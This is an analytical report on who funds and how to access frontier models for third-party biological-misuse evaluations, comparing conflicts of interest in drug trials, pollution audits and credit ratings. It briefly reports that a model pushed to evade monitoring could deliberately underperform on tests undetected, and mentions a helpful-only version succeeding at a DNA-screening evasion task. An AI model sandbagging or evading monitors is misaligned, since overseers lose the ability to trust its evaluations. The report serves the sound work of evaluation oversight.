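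Oostrom found that across 509 published trials of psychiatric drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer had a financial tie to the trial. Companies also tended to test better drugs and choose weaker competitors, but her comparison removes both effects. Antidepressants account for most of the result, and the effect was not statistically significant for antipsychotics alone.

Most of the difference seems to come from trials that the sponsors never published. Oostrom estimated that these could account for about half of the effect under one set of assumptions and about 90% under another, though with large margins of error. The differences in trial design that she could observe accounted for about 4%, but the confidence interval extends to 45%, so design may matter much more. The effect became smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to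 register trials before enrolling patients. Other publication rules were changing too, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

Lundh and his colleagues searched for papers only up to 2015, and there seems to be no later update of their review. A newer analysis that Lundh co-wrote, *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023), is less damning. It pooled eight studies covering 2,725 trials and compared treatment effects in commercially funded trials with those in other trials, using a ratio that falls below 1 when the commercial trials exaggerate. The overall ratio was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.06, so there may be no difference.

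Among the eight studies, the ratio was 1.06 in those that considered only whether a company had paid, and 0.88, an exaggeration of 12%, in those that considered whether the company was in a position to influence the trial. Nejstgaard and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance, but they say it needs confirmation. If it is confirmed, company funding distorts a trial's results much less when the company stays out of the design, analysis and writing.

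The drug evidence carries over to AI imperfectly, largely because drug companies want to find an effect, while developers who sponsor misuse tests would generally prefer to find none. Careless testing tends to hide real effects. A drug trial with too few patients, or with patients who forget to take their pills, will tend to miss a real benefit, which usually hurts the sponsor. In a misuse test, too few participants, poor prompts or bored volunteers all make uplift harder to detect, which helps the developer.

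This may be part of the reason company-sponsored drug trials do so well on checks of their methods. We shouldn't expect developer-funded uplift trials to do as well unless someone insists on it. When a developer reports that a trial found "no significant uplift", a sensible first question is how large an uplift the trial could have detected.

AI testers also have more freedom than drug researchers in designing their tests. The antidepressant trials Oostrom studied mostly used the same depression scale and measured patients after about eight weeks. Two teams testing the same model for biological misuse may not have a single task in common, so design choices could account for a much larger share of any bias in AI testing than the 4% she found.

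It would also be hard to estimate how many AI tests go unpublished. Oostrom could count 163 registered antidepressant trials, only 23% of which had results in her data. There seems to be no general register of AI tests that would allow a similar count, so an outsider who sees three reassuring reports can't tell whether three tests were run or ten.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence that changing how evaluators are hired and paid can change what they report. Industrial plants there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 such plants to a new auditing system for two years.

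Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements received higher fees.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also had technicians repeat measurements at plants under the old system to see how often the usual audits were wrong. The auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for particles in the air, but 59% of the repeat measurements were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance for about 29% of readings. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants polluted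 less.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from picking more honest auditors.

The old system had many rules against cheating. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But the regulator trusted the audits so little that it hardly used them. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped measurements. A developer that pays far less than the work costs might similarly get benchmarks that the evaluator ran once, with default settings.

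Because the researchers made all these changes together, nobody knows how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would have worked alone. If a central fund had paid auditors but plants could still choose them, plants would have kept looking for lenient ones. If auditors had received higher fees without any repeat checks, plants could still have bribed them. The extra pay for accuracy probably had its own effect, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped when it began. But this evidence is weaker because the extra pay began at the same time for every plant in the new system.

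The central fund also held money that the researchers had raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test a fund that polluters themselves pay into. Such a fund would be closer to the pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose for AI companies.

The repeat measurements would be hard to copy in AI. A technician can measure a chimney again ten days later and get close to the truth. There is no comparable measurement of how much a model would help a real attacker, and repeating a wet-lab trial might cost another $1.75 million. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be even harder, because nobody could say which of two conflicting expert judgements was accurate.

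A second team can at least rerun a benchmark if the developer keeps the same version of the model available. If the second team gets a much higher score with the same questions and version, the first team must have failed to draw out what the model could do, unless the gap is due to chance. A lower score would be little evidence against the first result. Repeat tests are therefore best at catching underestimates of a model's ability, which are the errors a developer would be least likely to complain about.

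Random assignment would probably achieve less in AI than it did in Gujarat. In the first year, 42 audit firms were working for the plants in the study, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could use, but only a few organisations can test models for biological misuse. Choosing one of three evaluators at random takes the choice away from the developer, but if all three hope for other work from that developer, each still has a reason to be lenient.

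New payment rules are also unlikely to cut false reports by 80% in AI testing. Many of the auditors in Gujarat appear to have invented their readings, and there seems to be no evidence that AI evaluators do anything like that. The rules would therefore have less to correct, and the remaining problems would be in effort and emphasis, which are harder to detect than an invented number.

### Bond ratings

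Credit rating agencies are in some ways a closer comparison, since they sell expert judgements and depend on their reputations. They rate bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge investors for its ratings, but in July 1974 it began charging borrowers instead, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978.

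S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's on average before the switch, then rose until there was no difference. A general change in the economy should have affected both agencies' ratings of the same bond, so the change of payer is the most likely explanation.

The rise was modest, at about 20% of a rating category by Jiang and colleagues' estimate, which is equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. They estimate that it saved the borrower $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. But ratings rose only where S&P had more reason to please the borrower, either because it could expect higher fees or because the borrower's credit was weaker. If AI evaluators behaved the same way, most of their reports might be fine, and any leniency would show up in tests for their biggest clients and in tests of models that only just passed.

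S&P's ratings rose even though it had far more clients than any AI evaluator has, which is not encouraging. But other differences favor AI evaluators. SecureBio's staff, for example, presumably care about the answer for reasons other than the fee.

The comparison with Moody's can't show which ratings were right, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors were paying. Judging that requires knowing which borrowers failed to repay. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than similar companies but defaulted just as often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they demanded a discount on those companies' bonds.

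AI has no equivalent of a default rate. Biological attacks are so rare that an evaluator could be too lenient for years before anyone found out. Readers who suspected leniency would have no track record for judging how much to discount the evaluator's reports.

Having the users of a report pay for it, as investors once did for credit ratings, can also bias the result. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which people who rated companies for investors leaned towards the rating that suited their client's position. They leaned less when the company had more sophisticated investors who might examine the rating. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. An insurer that paid for an AI test could put similar pressure on the testers.

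The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends charging borrowers for ratings, arguing that it gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage-backed bonds of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. That is a reasonable defence of the order in which the agencies ranked the bonds, but the ratings could still have been too high, as critics complain, because raising every rating by one category would leave the order unchanged.

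The same distinction is useful for AI tests. A lenient evaluator that gives every model the same tasks and applies the same standard may still correctly identify the most dangerous model, but its judgement that all of them are safe enough to release would deserve much less trust.

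## Where the money comes from now

Tests of AI-enabled biological misuse have at least five kinds of payer: the developer, funds that several developers share, philanthropists, governments and universities. Bond raters have had two, the investor and the borrower. Published sums usually cover everything an organisation does, and biology may be a small part of that, so it is hard to say how much anyone spends on these tests. It is easier to work out who chooses the question, how quickly the money arrives and which result the payer would prefer.

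### Developers

Developers often hire outside testers for a week or two before a launch and rarely publish the fees. SecureBio discloses in each public report whether a developer covered its costs, but the earlier figure of $51,000 may be the best public estimate of the price of a week's testing.

Developers can fund tests more quickly than any other payer because they don't need to convince a grant committee and they know before anyone else when a model will be ready. They also decide which model to submit and what they want to find out, although an evaluator can insist on using its own methods.

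A reassuring result helps the developer launch on time, while a worrying one can delay the launch or lead to stricter safeguards that irritate customers. But developers don't always want their models to score low. Drug companies might pay for a model that outperforms virologists, and a developer would rather learn about a weakness before the launch than after. The pressure for reassuring results is therefore probably strongest on claims about safeguards.

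When Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture would work inside the company, it said it would pay for them directly because the work was urgent. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes Anthropic's view that funding should eventually "come from pooled or government sources".

Investors sometimes provide an evaluator's first funding. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, according to CNBC. But investors expect a return, which has to come from customers, and the main customers for tests of biological misuse are the few companies that build the most capable models. An evaluator funded by investors would therefore probably end up depending on those companies for revenue.

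### Industry pools

The main industry funding pool is the AI Safety Fund, which started in 2023 with just over $10 million from developers and philanthropists. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes two biological benchmarks that the fund paid for. One is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. The other, from the company Nemesys Insights, has about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, and the Forum was waiting for an information hazard review before releasing it.

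The fund chooses a broad topic and applicants propose the test. This takes longer than hiring an evaluator directly, since applicants have to respond to a call for proposals and the projects can last a year. But the delay matters less for a benchmark, which testers can use on many models.

A pool also removes one temptation for developers, because when several companies pay for a set of questions, none of them can be sure whose model will look worst on it. They still share an interest in tests that make the whole industry look safe. The virology test is some evidence that this interest doesn't always determine the results, since developers helped pay for it and their own models went on to match or beat every expert.

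The Forum is less well placed to pay for a judgment of one member's model. The other members could be too harsh because they compete with that company, or too lenient because their own models may be judged next, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

The Forum also joined Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, to fund a large wet-lab study of novices with and without AI. The Forum's description of the study closely matches Active Site's 2025 trial. The Forum promised that an "independent advisory board" would review the results and decide when to release them. If this was the board of Active Site's trial, it was not fully independent, because funders' representatives held two of its ten seats. They could not outvote the other members, but they could learn the results early and argue about the wording.

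### Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of SecureBio's main supporters. In November 2024 it recommended a grant of $4 million over three years for SecureBio's general work. Others usually pay for the grants it recommends. For example, Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* records a $3.43 million grant to SecureBio's detection programme in February 2025 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

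A grant for general work is unusually valuable to an evaluator because it lets the evaluator choose which questions to study and turn down a developer's contract without laying off staff. The $4 million comes to about $1.3 million a year, enough for about 26 one-week tests or about three quarters of a wet-lab trial like Active Site's. SecureBio has to spread the money over all its work on pandemics, so the amount available for testing models must be much smaller.

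The largest philanthropic commitment with a clear link to misuse testing funds Canary, a joint project of METR and RAND, an American policy research institute. RAND (2024) announced about $38 million for it from The Audacious Project, a group of donors hosted by the conference organisation TED. METR was to study whether models can act autonomously, and RAND was to study misuse in biology and other fields. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million, which leaves about $21 million for RAND. According to RAND's *Canary*, RAND also supports related research from its own discretionary funds.

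The two organisations planned to share their tools with other researchers and to test each new generation of models before release. Donors can pay for the sharing without anyone's permission, but testing before release depends on developers handing over the models.

Large philanthropic grants are slow. The Audacious Project, for instance, selects one group of projects a year. If a developer offers an evaluator a model that will launch in three weeks, the evaluator has no time to apply for such a grant and must already have funding. This is another reason to fund organisations as well as individual tests.

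A donor who has warned about engineered pandemics for years will look far-sighted if a test finds a large uplift. A small uplift should be welcome too, since the donor could then spend the money on something more urgent, but the staff who run the programme might welcome it less. These incentives to find a large uplift are the opposite of a developer's. Splitting the cost of a test between a donor and a developer wouldn't cancel out their biases, because the donor is more likely to influence which danger the evaluator studies, and the developer is more likely to influence how much time the evaluator has to study it.

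### Governments

Britain spends far more on AISI, its national testing institute, than the United States spends on CAISI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports government funding of £360 million (about $480 million) for AISI and about $10 million for CAISI in 2026. The British figure appears to cover several years, so the annual gap is smaller than these numbers suggest. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Both institutes also test for other dangers, such as hacking.

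One wet-lab trial like Active Site's would use more than a sixth of CAISI's budget for the year, while AISI could pay for several. A standing institute can start quickly because its staff already have salaries and security clearances. It also chooses its own questions within its government's priorities.

Governments also buy tests from outsiders. CAISI has given SecureBio a contract for biological evaluations, and the European Commission later gave a three-year contract to a consortium that includes SecureBio and Nemesys Insights. According to SecureBio, the work for the Commission includes adapting existing tests, writing new ones to fill gaps, checking their quality and comparing models with human experts. The industry's fund and the Commission have therefore both paid the same two organisations for biological tests. This is efficient, but a blind spot at either organisation could affect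 both sets of tests.

Public contracts can lag behind the need for them. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, the nonprofit that leads SecureBio's consortium, to test whether models manipulate people. The tests were for the Commission's AI Office, which Founders Pledge thought lacked the capacity to enforce its own rules. The grant in effect helped the office act sooner. Donors could do the same for biology, for instance by paying for a human baseline while officials are still drafting the tender.

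American national laboratories can spend part of their budgets on research they choose themselves, which could include tests like these. It is hard to find out how much they spend on such tests. The laboratories also have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, which a private funder would find difficult to obtain at any price.

A government's interest in the result is harder to predict than a company's. A worrying finding helps a testing institute justify its budget, but it may embarrass ministers who are trying to attract AI companies. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes Britain as trying to be an "honest broker" that stays relevant even though it lags behind the United States and China in building advanced models. Such a country needs credible tests, but it also needs the companies to keep talking to it.

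### Universities

University researchers usually choose their own questions and publish under their own names. A result in either direction can make a good paper, although a surprising one is easier to publish than another finding of no clear effect. They may still need outside money. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes CRUX, a series of evaluations funded by Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Princeton AI Lab. In its first study, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store for about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app. The team plans a new evaluation every month or two.

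None of that is biology, but it suggests what a small budget can do when a test needs no laboratory. An ordinary research grant could also cover the $7,000 that Liu and colleagues paid their experts for the baseline in *ABC-Bench*, but not a wet-lab trial with 150 people. No university seems to have paid by itself for a published biological uplift trial of that size.

Universities are slow to start studies involving human participants or dangerous subjects because ethics and safety committees have to approve them. They are better at work that can wait, such as checking whether an automated grader agrees with experts or rerunning someone else's benchmark on an open-weight model.

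### The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio

The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million grant to SecureBio is harder to classify than the funding described so far. It pays for a year of work on an early-warning system for germs, not for tests of AI models. The system reads the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs without looking for any particular germ. SecureBio plans to get usable results three days after taking a sample instead of fourteen, and to collect nasal swabs in three more cities.

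The foundation is legally separate from the company, but its endowment is a stake of about 25% in OpenAI, and the two boards are almost identical. The talks that led to the grant also began inside the company. In May 2025 the head of SecureBio's detection division met an OpenAI employee who worked on national security policy, and later met Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders. The employee and Zaremba then both moved to the foundation. According to Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Zaremba runs its AI resilience programme, which covers biosecurity.

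The foundation therefore has a large financial interest in OpenAI's reputation. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the foundation's stake would be worth $250 billion. A report that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost the foundation $2.5 billion, or about 145 times the grant. A report on biology would rarely do that much damage, and there is no sign that the foundation made the grant to influence one, but it still has a financial interest in the results.

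SecureBio's incentive is more immediate. If a harsh report on an OpenAI model lowered the chance of a second grant of the same size by five percentage points, the expected loss would be $860,000, about 17 times the estimated price of a one-week test. On these invented figures, the indirect tie would be a much stronger incentive than OpenAI's payment for the test, but only if the people writing the report cared about the other division's income.

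SecureBio has tried to keep the grant separate from its AI work. Its detection and AI divisions have separate leaders and budgets, and it keeps the grant in its own account. The foundation required that none of the money pay for AI work. Detection staff don't review the AI team's reports before publication. The AI team did know about the grant in advance and encouraged the detection division to accept it. But SecureBio published its criticisms of GPT-5.5 while the foundation was still deciding on the grant, which suggests that the separation worked at least once.

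The head of the detection division, who negotiated the grant, doesn't claim this removes the risk. He thinks an explicit demand for kinder reports is unlikely, and worries more that reports might gradually become more generous without anyone asking. He has invited readers to point out any report that seems unfairly kind to OpenAI, or unfairly harsh because SecureBio was overcompensating. He says that if anyone used the detection money to pressure the AI team, he would make it public and, if necessary, resign.

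His largest concern about the grant is that OpenAI could point to it as proof that it takes biological risk seriously, and so escape some of the pressure to take more expensive measures. This could happen even if every SecureBio report were fair.

He also considers OpenAI's direct payments for tests the closer tie, because no barrier protects the AI team from them. He is right about the barrier, but $17.2 million is so much more than the likely price of a test that it isn't obvious which tie is stronger. One critic suggested that a multi-year grant would have left SecureBio freer than a one-year grant. This seems correct, since renewal would come up less often, but SecureBio had asked for only one year.

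More grants like this may follow. Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, says it expects to spend at least $1 billion within a year across all its programmes, and he lists "independent testing and evaluations" among the work it wants to support. If the foundation paid SecureBio's AI team directly, separate budgets would no longer help, and a sensible evaluator would treat the foundation's money much like OpenAI's own.

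### Staff donations and shareholdings

SecureBio could have turned the grant down. The head of its detection division estimates that refusing money connected to OpenAI would have delayed the work by about six months. He thinks refusing all money connected to AI companies would have been far harder, because the division would probably have had to shrink a great deal or do less valuable work to please other donors. He counts donations from Anthropic employees as such money, and perhaps Coefficient Giving's grants too.

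SecureBio accepts donations from Anthropic employees and also tests Anthropic's models. Employees who donate to an evaluator may sincerely want tougher tests, but much of their wealth can be in company shares, so a damaging report could reduce both their willingness to give and the amount they have available. An evaluator with a dozen such donors depends less on any one of them, but if they all work for the same company and hold its shares, one bad month for the company would affect them all.

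Some philanthropists have similar ties. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Outsiders cannot easily establish how much of these investments the two men still control. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists Tallinn as the source of grants to METR and SecureBio, although the site's own check could confirm only part of the record. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, funds Schmidt Sciences, which supports METR and the Princeton evaluations.

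This kind of search can turn up links too remote to matter. MacKenzie Scott, for example, belongs to the group that funded Canary, and her fortune consists largely of shares in Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. But she seems very unlikely to check how RAND described a Claude model before deciding on her next gift. A useful test is whether the donor would notice a particular report and could plausibly respond to it. The OpenAI Foundation would notice a report on GPT-5.5, and so might an Anthropic employee who gives to SecureBio because of its work on AI.

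People also move between these organisations. Taylor announced Jacob Trefethen, formerly of Coefficient Giving, as head of the foundation's life sciences work. Such moves make it harder to find a funder whose staff have no friends or former colleagues at the companies under test, though they are unsurprising in a small field and don't prove that anyone has behaved badly.

### METR's refusal of company money

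METR has gone further than most evaluators in cutting financial ties to AI companies. It refuses their money and can't take donations made or directed by employees of the companies building the most advanced models. METR lists foundations, individuals, pooled funds and AISI among its supporters, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office.

The ban on employees' donations is newer than the rest. In an earlier account of METR's finances, its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and employees' donations stayed below half of METR's funding. METR has presumably found that it can do without these donations.

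METR's fundraising suggests that an evaluator can refuse company money and still grow. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC puts its total contributions for 2024 at $13.6 million, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because donors may pay commitments over several years.

METR still accepts valuable help that isn't cash. AI companies give it free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and it has disclosed that these tokens give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Anthropic has also given six METR researchers company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR's own offices are in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and some METR employees have close personal relationships with people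 who work at those companies, according to NPR.

The free tokens are probably the least troubling form of in-kind support. If a company withdrew them, METR could use some of its $71 million to buy model use at the normal price, but it could not buy an unreleased model or a desk inside Anthropic. In-kind support creates the most dependence when the recipient can't buy the same thing.

A biological evaluator may find it difficult to copy METR's success. METR is best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete, which interests many donors who are not especially concerned about pandemics. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* also reports that Barnes was struggling to hire enough researchers, even with the money raised. A biological evaluator with $71 million would face the same problem in a smaller labour market.

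### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government combined public money and company support in one organisation, the AI Biosecurity Lab. The government committed £100 million. According to its announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer republished, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The government also hopes to attract philanthropic money.

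The lab will initially work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures, though newspaper readers could easily have thought the £300 million was for testing AI models. Testing models remains AISI's job, and AISI's extra £120 million is a separate part of the same package.

The companies' £200 million is also worth less than the same amount in cash. The lab can spend a company's credits only on that company's products, which probably cost the company less than the list price to provide. If, hypothetically, Anthropic spent 40 pence to supply £1 of model use, £100 million in credits would cost it £40 million.

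Credits are almost useless for some kinds of research because they can't pay participants' wages or rent a laboratory bench. At the $15 per million tokens assumed earlier, £100 million (about $134 million) in credits would buy almost nine trillion tokens, more than six million times the most that any participant in Active Site's trial used in eight weeks. Credits suit the lab's actual plans much better, since a team that designs vaccines or searches for outbreaks with AI agents could use enormous amounts of computing.

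OpenAI's share will come through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes the programme as giving selected governments and developers free access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research. The companies benefit because scientists who build their tools around one company's model are likely to keep using it after the credits run out. They also get good publicity and a closer relationship with a government whose institute tests their models.

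That relationship is already close. Reid notes that Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, had previously advised the British prime minister on AI. This isn't evidence of a bargain, and Clifford's knowledge of both sides may have helped to set up a useful laboratory. But if AISI published a severe report on a Claude model, the government would be criticising a company while one of its own new laboratories relied on that company's credits.

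The lab will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee. It could avoid a conflict of interest by never evaluating its suppliers' models. If it later tests them, it would do better to fund that work from the £100 million of public money and keep the companies' credits for research on countermeasures.

### Matching the payer to the test

Developers can reasonably pay for repeat runs of an existing benchmark, because these leave the evaluator little discretion. The money for writing a benchmark should come from someone with no particular model to defend, because the writer decides what counts as dangerous knowledge and how strong the human expert baseline has to be. Wet-lab trials involve even more discretion and cost far more than most single grants, so they are well suited to public money or joint funding from several funders.

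The table is a guide, based on that reasoning, to where each source's money would do the most good. Many tests will need more than one payer.

| Source | Tests it suits best | Why | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Benchmark runs, agent tasks and red teaming before a launch | It can pay quickly and supply the model | It gains from a reassuring result, especially on safeguards |
| Industry pool | New benchmarks and a share of wet-lab trials | Several companies share the cost, and none knows whose model will do worst | All of them gain if the industry looks safe |
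| Philanthropy | Human baselines, uplift trials and evaluators' running costs | It can let the evaluator choose the question | Large grants are slow, and some donors have ties to AI companies |
| Government | Large wet-lab trials and red teaming that draws on secret information | It has the biggest budgets and cleared staff | Tenders are slow, and ministers may want to please the companies |
| University | Small benchmarks, checks on other people's methods and tests of open-weight models | Researchers choose their own questions and publish the answers | Approvals are slow, and budgets rarely stretch to a large trial |

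## Getting access to unreleased and modified models

Of the payers in that table, only the developer can also supply an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. A government or donor can pay for virologists, a laboratory and months of analysis, but the evaluator still has to ask the developer for the model. Which version the developer provides, and for how long, can affect the test's result more than who pays for it.

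### Why the version matters

Refusals can hide a model's abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model launched in September 2026, gives Astra's score on the laboratory troubleshooting test with 52 protocols as 48.4% overall and 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. If the adjustment simply leaves out the refused questions, Astra refused about 24% of the questions. Without refusals, it could have scored anywhere from 48%, if it got all of those questions wrong, to 72%, if it got them all right.

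The adjusted score assumes that the refused questions were about as hard as the rest. This is doubtful, since a model is most likely to refuse the questions that look most dangerous. The assumption doesn't affect the conclusion here, because even the lowest estimate is above OpenAI's threshold of 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. If the threshold had been 60%, it would have been unclear whether Astra had reached it.

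A helpful-only model removes most of this guesswork, but it shows what the model can do under conditions ordinary users don't face. In SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the launch version refused the task about evading the checks that synthetic DNA suppliers run on orders. The helpful-only version succeeded against one commercial system in the large majority of attempts, though SecureBio thought the model's approach would be inconvenient for a real attacker.

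Someone who tested only the helpful-only version might have concluded that anyone with an account could get the same help. Even the two results together would have been misleading about the safeguards, because the outright refusal on one task was a poor guide to how Sol handled dangerous requests in general. After Sol's limited release, SecureBio gave it a mixture of high-risk and harmless prompts. Sol answered 99% of the harmless ones but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%.

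A helpful-only version may also differ from the launch version in more than its refusals. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, OpenAI reports scores of 0.40 for Astra and 0.35 for the helpful-only version. On another prediction test, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, 0.45 against 0.42. These differences may be due to chance or a side effect of training the two versions differently, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence that the launch version has abilities its scores don't reflect.

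Access also affects whether a result arrives in time to be useful. OpenAI released Sol to a limited group on June 26, 2026, and published Astra's safety report 69 days later. If Active Site had started an eight-week wet-lab trial on the day of Sol's release, the last session would have ended less than two weeks before Astra came out, with the analysis still to do. The trial couldn't have influenced the decision to release Sol and would probably have been too late for Astra as well.

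### What each level of access adds

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the kinds of access developers could give outside evaluators. The most basic is the public interface, with its safeguards on. Companies also limit how many questions a customer can ask in a given time, so an evaluator may get too few attempts for a reliable score.

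With the outer filters off, evaluators can see how the model itself responds. GPT-5.5 was tested this way, but its own refusals still hid a good deal. It wholly or partly refused 23% of attempts at one agent task. SecureBio (2026) also found it hard to establish how much the model knew about the specialities of two of its three experts, because the model refused so many of their questions. The experts' opinions would presumably have been most valuable on these subjects.

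A helpful-only version also lacks the trained refusals. Evaluators can learn more from it if they can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. According to Charnock and colleagues, this helps evaluators tell a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a real lack of ability. But the chain of thought may be becoming less reliable. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught.

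Fine-tuning, or further training on examples that the evaluator chooses, gives a better estimate of the most a model could do. It matters most for models that users can fine-tune themselves, since an attacker could do the same. At about the same level of access, a developer can share log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word fragment. In the earlier example, the dangerous answer appeared on one attempt in ten. If that answer were a single word, an evaluator with log-probabilities could read the 10% directly instead of trying 20 times. Log-probabilities are less helpful for a long laboratory plan, which a model could word in many ways.

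The deepest access is to the model's internal calculations. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet studied these in closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private. That may be changing, as OpenAI announced in November 2026 that researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, would analyse its models during training. But according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their work concerns debugging and alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

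Inside information can be as useful to an evaluator as deeper access to the model. If an evaluator knows that the developer removed some virology from the training data, it can check whether fine-tuning restores the missing knowledge. If it has the developer's own test results, it can compare them with its findings. Developers sometimes offer only a brief assurance that the results are consistent. OpenAI, for instance, once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The assurance was of some use, but METR had no way to check it.

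Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels, each of which includes the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Inside information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Questions and answers, early checkpoints, a helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from training, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days |
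| 2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Detailed settings, how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | Internal calculations, more flexible fine-tuning, full access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

They think developers could offer the second level today. Developers mainly worry that evaluators might leak trade secrets, carry know-how from one company to another or misuse the model, and that supervising them takes up staff time. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and recording their activity.

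These precautions seem sensible, but the scale is a poor guide to biological risk because it mostly ranks access by how much of a model's workings the evaluator can see. A thief trying to copy a company's technology would most want the third level, while someone planning an attack would probably need only a helpful-only model, which is in the first. A developer may therefore have good reason to be more careful with a helpful-only model than its place in the table suggests.

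### Four days with Astra

SecureBio had a good range of versions for its Astra test but very little time to use them. It had a pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two configurations with safeguards. OpenAI agreed to five business days, but SecureBio received four, according to SecureBio's disclosure, which NPR quotes. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio helped write for the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

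NPR reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment but doesn't say what it cut. OpenAI's summary of the results gives no score for SecureBio's molecular biology test and doesn't mention the laboratory robot, although SecureBio had used both for GPT-5.6 Sol. These may be the parts SecureBio cut, but OpenAI may have left the results out of its summary, or SecureBio may have replaced the tests for other reasons.

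The results for a task in which models try to reproduce published AI tools for biology offer a stronger clue. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the original tools' performance, and OpenAI gives 69% for Sol "across the same six tasks". But SecureBio had earlier reported an average of 82% for Sol, so the Astra test probably used only some of the original tasks. A reader would see almost no progress between the models from 82% to 83%, but a large improvement from 69% to 83%.

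SecureBio found worrying results despite the short window. Astra was the first model it had tested to produce usable protein designs within the limits of one task. The helpful-only version also gave the first answer to earn full marks on the DNA screening task, though SecureBio's experts weren't sure it would work in practice. With another two weeks, they could have repeated the task many more times to see whether that answer was a fluke. More time can correct false alarms as well as reveal missed dangers, but a rushed test usually provides the weakest evidence when it finds nothing.

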